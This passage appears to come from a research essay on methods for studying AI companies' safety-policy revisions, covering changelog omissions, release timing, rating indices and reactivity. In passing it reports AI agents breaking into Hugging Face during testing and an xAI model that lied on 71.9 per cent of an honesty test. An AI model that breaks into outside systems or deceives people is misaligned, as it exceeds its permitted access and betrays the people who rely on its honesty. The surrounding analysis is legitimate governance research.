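Process tracing can also test explanations of a pattern across several revisions. Zhu studied eight revisions and found that companies announced weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. Zhu considers two explanations. The first is structural secrecy, in which the people who write a changelog know about the changes they intended but miss many of the others. Zhu argues that this could explain why some changes go unannounced, but not why companies are less clear about weakened commitments. The second is decoupling, which predicts that a company will say less about the commitments it weakens. Zhu therefore concludes that the pattern fits decoupling, but does not infer that anyone intended it.

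This argument assumes that structural secrecy hides good and bad news equally, which is doubtful. Before the Challenger launch, engineers shortened their account of the O-ring problem at every level of review, so the division of labour filtered out bad news in particular. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if the person compiling a changelog asks each team what it has added. A team that had dropped an old promise might have nothing to report, even if nobody was trying to hide the change.

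Zhu also mentions a more innocent possibility, that the people who write changelogs champion the new measures. Someone who has spent months designing a risk report will describe it in detail and may barely remember the clause it replaced. This predicts the direction of the silence as well as decoupling does. Public evidence gives only limited help in choosing between them:

| Observation | Decoupling | Structural secrecy, as Zhu describes it | Authors champion new measures | What Zhu found |
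|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies identify weakenings less clearly than strengthenings | Expected | No prediction | Expected | Yes, 70% not fully announced against 52% |
| Companies more often leave weakenings out altogether | Expected | No prediction | Expected | Hardly, 33% against 30% |
| Companies identify entirely new commitments most clearly | Possible | No prediction | Expected | No, 62% not fully announced |
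| Someone deleted an accurate description of a weakening from a draft | Possible | Not expected | Not expected | No public evidence |

Neither decoupling nor the innocent reading predicts the second row very well. A company trying to keep bad news quiet could leave a weakening out of its summary, and an author who had forgotten the old clause would leave it out too. Companies often mentioned the change, but in general terms that did not reveal that it weakened the policy. Decoupling can explain this as careful vagueness, since a word such as "sharpened" sounds like disclosure, but structural secrecy can explain it as ordinary summarising.

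The third row counts against the innocent reading because a champion should remember new commitments best. But 57 of the 151 new commitments come from Meta's 2026 revision, and a changelog covering that many additions would be vague about some of them whoever wrote it, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

Part of the gap may also come from the coding, because Zhu counted mixed changes as weakenings. A company that described only the stricter part of a mixed change would then count as failing to identify a weakening. Companies also failed to identify 74 per cent of removals, which raises the figure for weakenings, and a deleted sentence may be easier to overlook than a rewritten one. A better comparison would match weakenings and strengthenings of similar size and leave out mixed changes.

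A larger problem for decoupling is that most of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, though an organisation that ignores inconvenient rules has little reason to do so. Deleting a promise that nobody was keeping would bring the text closer to practice. New laws may explain the weakening, since ignoring a promise became riskier once a regulator could fine a company for breaking it. But weakenings also outnumbered strengthenings before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

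Anthropic's revisions show why counting changes cannot settle this. Its first major revision is the one exception among the eight, with a strict rate 15 points higher for strengthenings than for weakenings. By that measure, it is evidence against decoupling. But in the same revision, Anthropic did not mention that it had weakened its promise to pause, arguably the most important change. In February 2026, it explained its further retreat from that promise at length but left out many smaller changes.

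A researcher with access to the policy's authors could distinguish between these explanations with fairly little effort by asking each author, before showing them anything, to list the changes they remembered. If they remembered the weakened clauses but had left them out of the changelog, forgetfulness would be a poor explanation, and the researcher could ask who had decided what to include. If they remembered only the new measures, that would support the innocent explanation. If the person who wrote the changelog had also drafted the weakened clauses, division of labour would be hard to accept as the reason for the omission.

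### What timing can prove

Critics are often suspicious when a company loosens its policy shortly before releasing a model. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third tier of safeguards. According to Anthropic, the old standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, as Obsolete noted at the time, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to trigger that tier.

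A model release within eight days of a policy revision is less surprising if the company releases models often. If Anthropic released a model every eight weeks and revised its policy on dates unrelated to its releases, a release would follow a revision within eight days about one time in seven. If it released one every four weeks, this would happen about two times in seven. Frequent revisions also make such timing more likely by chance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, never more than 43 days apart. Any model it released between those dates would therefore have come at most 43 days after a new version.

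Even when coincidence is unlikely, the timing of a change has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have changed the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. Or staff may have worked out what the standard should mean only when they had to apply it, since people often read a rule more carefully as a deadline approaches and might conclude in good faith that it is too strict. Both explanations predict a change just before the release, so the date does little to show which is right.

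Karnofsky provides some support for each explanation. He recalls that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees who had authorised access to the weights, which suggests a real need for clarification. But he also writes that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having", so the deadline mattered too. A dated internal assessment of Opus 4 against the old wording would help a great deal in deciding between the explanations. If it showed that the company had already met the old standard, Anthropic had no need to loosen it for this release. If it showed that the company had failed on this point a few days before the revision, the case that Anthropic changed the rule in order to pass would be much stronger.

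Timing is more conclusive when it rules out an explanation, because a cause can't come after its effect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped both the threshold and that commitment in version 3.0 of its safety policy. The disclosure can't have started the rewrite, which Karnofsky had been pushing for since February 2025, but the difficulty of ruling out a crossing may have affected when Anthropic finished the rewrite or what it did with this threshold.

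To make this kind of argument, a researcher needs to know when the company decided on the change, not just when it published it. Under California's thirty-day limit, a company could release a model under a looser rule and publish the new text afterwards. Someone comparing only public dates would conclude that the revision came too late to have affected the release.

A short interval between a rule and its apparent breach can be better evidence about enforcement than about motive. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI replied that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Whether or not that reading is fair, xAI could hardly argue that a week-old rule was out of date, and the model must have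 been nearly finished when xAI published the rule. A researcher could therefore ask xAI whether anyone checked the model against the rule before the rule was published, and whether any draft included the exception for coding models.

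## Keeping a study valid while its subject changes

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their safety policies while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Anthropic then issued version 3.0 of its policy after the scoring had closed, while they were still writing the paper. Any study of these companies that takes more than a few months will probably run into the same problem. Its results may describe policies that are no longer in force, or mix up findings about two versions.

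### Policies that changed during a study

xAI published a draft policy in February 2025 and a final one in August. In the draft, it committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the final version, it says only that it "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", which became "we may notify". Because of these and similar changes, Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores on five criteria.

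| Criterion | xAI's score after the August revision |
|---|---|
| Outsiders verify that safeguards on released models work | 0% |
| Outsiders repeat the company's tests of its safeguards | 0% |
| External audit | 10% |
| Procedures for handling incidents | 50% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 25% |

xAI's total after the revision was 16 per cent. The comparison of the two texts gives the direction of each change in score but not its size, though the published weights allow a rough estimate. If xAI had scored two steps higher on all five criteria in February (25 per cent instead of 0, for example), its total would have been only about 2.5 points higher. A company can therefore drop its promise of independent testing with little effect on its overall score, so researchers who track these policies should follow individual criteria as well as totals.

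A change that may be more important appears in a footnote. According to the scorecard AI Lab Watch, xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

Rescoring a revised policy can also leave outdated descriptions elsewhere in the study. Stelling and colleagues lowered one of Google DeepMind's scores because version 3.0 of its policy no longer named the three councils that reviewed its decisions. Yet in their summary of the company, they still praise it for involving those councils. Anyone who reads only the summary will therefore read about the old version, even though the scores match the new one.

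### Precautions and their costs

A researcher should fix a cut-off date at the start and decide then how to handle later revisions. Stelling and colleagues rescored the two companies that revised their policies during the assessment, and stated that Anthropic's scores apply to version 2.2. This rule is reasonable, but it affects the ranking. Anthropic finished one point ahead of OpenAI and scored 50 per cent on the criterion about halting development when safeguards are not ready. If the weaker promise in version 3.0 scored only 10 per cent, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.3 points and, if nothing else changed, it would lose its lead. With a cut-off date, some results will be out of date when they appear. Choosing the date after seeing the revisions would be worse, because the researcher could then pick a date that produces the ranking they want.

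It also helps to attach every claim to a version of a policy instead of a company. "xAI's policy of August 2025 does not promise external testing" will remain true after xAI revises its policy, but the same claim without the date could become false. Zhu lists five versions of xAI's policy, so the company's name alone does not identify the text. Dated claims are clumsy to read, and they disappoint readers who want to know which company is safest today. Where a developer has replaced a file without changing its label, the researcher also has to give the date of the copy.

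Archiving needs a schedule because nobody knows when the next revision will come. Saving a copy every three months would have caught at most three of the five policy versions Anthropic issued between February and July 2026. Anthropic keeps its old versions online, but researchers can't count on other companies to do so. Weekly copies cost almost nothing to store and can date a change to within seven days. The main burden is checking the change alerts, most of which will be about formatting or broken links.

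Interviews are best done soon after a decision, before people have settled on a shared account of it. The best time may be after a company decides to revise its policy but before it publishes the new version, when nobody can yet adjust their memories to fit the final text. But early interviews are harder to get, and the researcher will have fewer documents to check the answers against. One compromise is a short early interview about dates, meetings and disagreements, followed by a longer one some months later.

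Researchers can also release their data so that others can add the next revision. Zhu has published the corpus, coding rules, coding sheets, notes on disputed cases and the scripts that calculate the results, so someone could code a new pair of versions and rerun the calculation. Preparing such a release takes time, the companies still own the copyright in their policies, and interview notes usually can't be made public. A new coder may also apply the rules differently, so anyone extending the data should first recode some of the old rows and report how often the new codes match the originals.

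### Predicting the next revision

Researchers explaining a past revision may shape their explanation to fit what they already know happened. They can test competing explanations better by writing down what each one predicts before the next revision appears. They had a chance to do this in August 2026, when news came out that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI was mainly responding to the breach, we would expect new clauses on internet access during training and on who can stop a test. If it was mainly responding to law, the new clauses should closely follow the duties in California's statute or the European Code and go little further. If it was mainly responding to competition, more of its safeguards should depend on what other developers do.

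Each prediction needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. "More attention to internal use" is too vague because almost any revision would satisfy it. A better prediction is "at least three new commitments that apply before release," which could turn out to be false. The researcher should also write down how probable the result would be under each rival explanation, since a result that is equally probable under all of them doesn't help choose between them.

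Zhu's study is a careful count, but its finding that companies announce weakenings less clearly than strengthenings comes from the same policy revisions that helped shape its categories. The day after the first pass, Zhu froze a second version of the coding rules, which settled six questions that the pass had raised and added the category "partially announced". Changing the rules like this is a normal part of developing a measure, but applying the second version, unchanged, to policy revisions that nobody had yet seen would be a stronger test.

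The main drawback of this approach is that it is slow. Suppose that under one explanation there is an 80 per cent chance that weakenings will be less clearly announced than strengthenings in any given revision, and under its rival the chance is 50 per cent. Each revision that shows this pattern multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 1.6, and each that does not multiplies them by 0.4. If four of the next five revisions show it, the odds grow by a factor of only 2.6, and collecting those five might take a year or more.

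Developers might also read the predictions and change what they write. The researcher can prevent this by publishing only a hash of the predictions file before the revision and releasing the file afterward, when anyone can use the hash to check that the predictions have not changed. The researcher has to release every set of predictions, because someone who published hashes of ten sets and revealed only the best one would seem much more perceptive than they were.

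### The trouble with measuring every year

Researchers who repeat a measurement to follow a changing subject may have to change the measure as well. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used 100 yes-or-no indicators to score ten AI companies on how much they disclosed about building, testing and distributing their most important models. Its creators wanted to encourage disclosure and track whether companies were becoming more transparent. They also planned to adjust the indicators as the technology changed, but each adjustment makes it harder to compare one year with another.

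A second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), kept the 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then replaced most of the indicators.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public material found by the researchers | Reports from all 14 companies | Reports from seven; researchers gathered material on six |
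| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 kept, 36 adapted from old ones, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Much of the rise and fall in the averages may come from changes in the study, though Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress has been reversed. In 2024, companies could publish new information in the reports they submitted, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. This was a real gain in transparency, but the researchers had prompted it by asking.

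The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Four of the thirteen companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index and scored badly. According to the published figures, the other nine averaged about 49, so excluding the newcomers removes roughly half of the apparent fall. The seven companies that submitted a report averaged about 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Since every company submitted one in 2024, it may be fairer to compare that year's average of 58 with the 54 for companies that submitted reports in 2025, though those seven may have been unusually open.

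Wan and colleagues had good reasons to change the indicators. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", which was uninformative. The new rules require the company to list the abilities it deliberately trained for, so a company that disclosed the same information in both years could lose the point. Some changes were more lenient. For example, a company can now earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

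The search for evidence also changed. For the six companies without reports, an AI agent searched alongside the researchers and found additional information for an average of 13 indicators per company. Better searching can raise a company's score even if it has disclosed nothing new, so researchers need to record how they searched as well as what they found.

These changes affect comparisons of single items less than comparisons of averages. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. This is good evidence that the company became less open about these items, regardless of how its total score changed. For the same reason, someone studying safety policies would learn more from the indicator on risk thresholds, which seven of the thirteen companies met in 2025, than from a total score that also covers training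 data and water use.

One remedy is to use both the old and new indicators for a year. Applying the 91 discarded or altered indicators to all thirteen companies would have required another 1,183 scoring decisions, each made by two people. Reporting the nine unchanged indicators separately would take less work, but they may not represent the rest. SaferAI faced a similar problem when it moved from rating all of a company's public documents in 2024 to rating only its safety policy. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed from now on, which will make later comparisons easier but may leave them with criteria that no longer fit the technology.

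### Developers who write for their raters

The transparency index provides unusually direct evidence of reactivity, a change in the subject's behaviour caused by being studied or rated. In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, from about 31 to 41. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Most of the score changes were responses to what companies said, though a few came from making the scoring more consistent.

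For a transparency index this may be a success, because publishing information is what it measures. But a company can raise the score of its safety policy by promising outside tests that nobody arranges. Stelling and colleagues note that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for reputation.

Laws can shape wording in the same way. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety policy in September 2025, two months after the European Code of Practice had named it as a systemic risk. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence of the Code's influence. They may well be right, but Google DeepMind could also have added the category because of its own research. Drafts from before July would help settle the question. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the Code, as the paper discloses, so if a company improves on both, a researcher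 should not count them as two fully independent judgements.

Companies may also face opposing incentives, because raters reward firm promises and regulators can fine companies for breaking them. So a policy could become vaguer while practice stayed the same or even improved.

To tell whether a developer has improved its practice or only the wording of its policy, a researcher can look for effects that rewording alone would not produce. Suppose a developer promises outside testing before each release. If it follows through, there should be contracts with testers, time set aside in release schedules, and eventually a problem that the testers found and the company fixed. The testers, who did not write the policy, should be able to confirm this. Testing should also continue for minor models released when no rating is due.

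Raters could publish most of their criteria in advance but keep a few sealed until after scoring, with a different sealed set each time. A company that had improved its overall practice should do better on some of the sealed criteria too, unlike one that had only copied the published checklist. Companies could fairly complain that nobody had told them what to disclose, so the sealed criteria should not count towards the ranking.

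In two documented cases, developers changed their disclosures or departure terms after outside pressure, though neither case involved the text of a safety policy. The first involved companies' responses to the transparency index. Wan and colleagues report that eight of their thirteen companies now disclose how they protect model weights from theft, partly because the index prompted new disclosures. Wang and colleagues had found that eleven of sixteen companies published nothing on this by the end of 2024. The two studies used different samples and criteria, so comparing their figures does not measure the index's effect. In the second case, OpenAI removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process in 2024, after Vox had reported on them. The reporting very likely influenced the removal, because the removal came afterward and closely matched the complaint.

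Researchers could look for the same effect in safety policies with the suggestions for improvement that Stelling and colleagues published alongside their 780 scores. They could count how many of these suggestions appear in the next version of each company's policy, then do the same for a list of equally sensible improvements that nobody had suggested. If companies adopted far more of the published suggestions, the ratings probably had some influence. Adoption alone would be weaker evidence of influence, because a company and its critics may notice the same gap independently.

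### Fast reports or slow ones

The best argument for publishing quickly is that a finding is most useful while someone can still act on it. If a researcher points out within a week that a company has dropped a commitment, staff can object, journalists can ask why, and the company can restore it in the next version. An article on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy that took six months to appear would describe a text the company had since replaced four times. The 2025 transparency index took a year to produce, and when it came out in December, its scores covered the models that had been the companies' flagships in May.

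The case for slower work is that early results can be badly wrong. For example, repeated checks cut Zhu's lenient rate of unannounced changes from 53 to 30 per cent. Anyone who had published the first figure would have told readers that companies failed to mention most of their changes, and a later correction would have reached fewer people. Such an error is serious when a study accuses a named company of hiding something. Peer reviewers have no stake in the result, but they seldom recode the data, so the most valuable checks are often the ones researchers do before submitting.

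Even studies done slowly contain mistakes. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 43 in one passage and 46 in another, apparently because one figure was left over from an earlier draft. A report should therefore have a version number and a list of corrections, however quickly or slowly it was produced.

Researchers can quickly publish what readers can check for themselves, but should take longer over findings that depend on judgement. Within a few days of a revision, they can release the saved files and a list of changed commitments, with the old and new passages side by side. They should hold back rates of unannounced change until a second person has coded the material independently. They should wait longer still to publish claims about why the company made the changes, until they have evidence from inside the company or have at least tested the main rival explanations.
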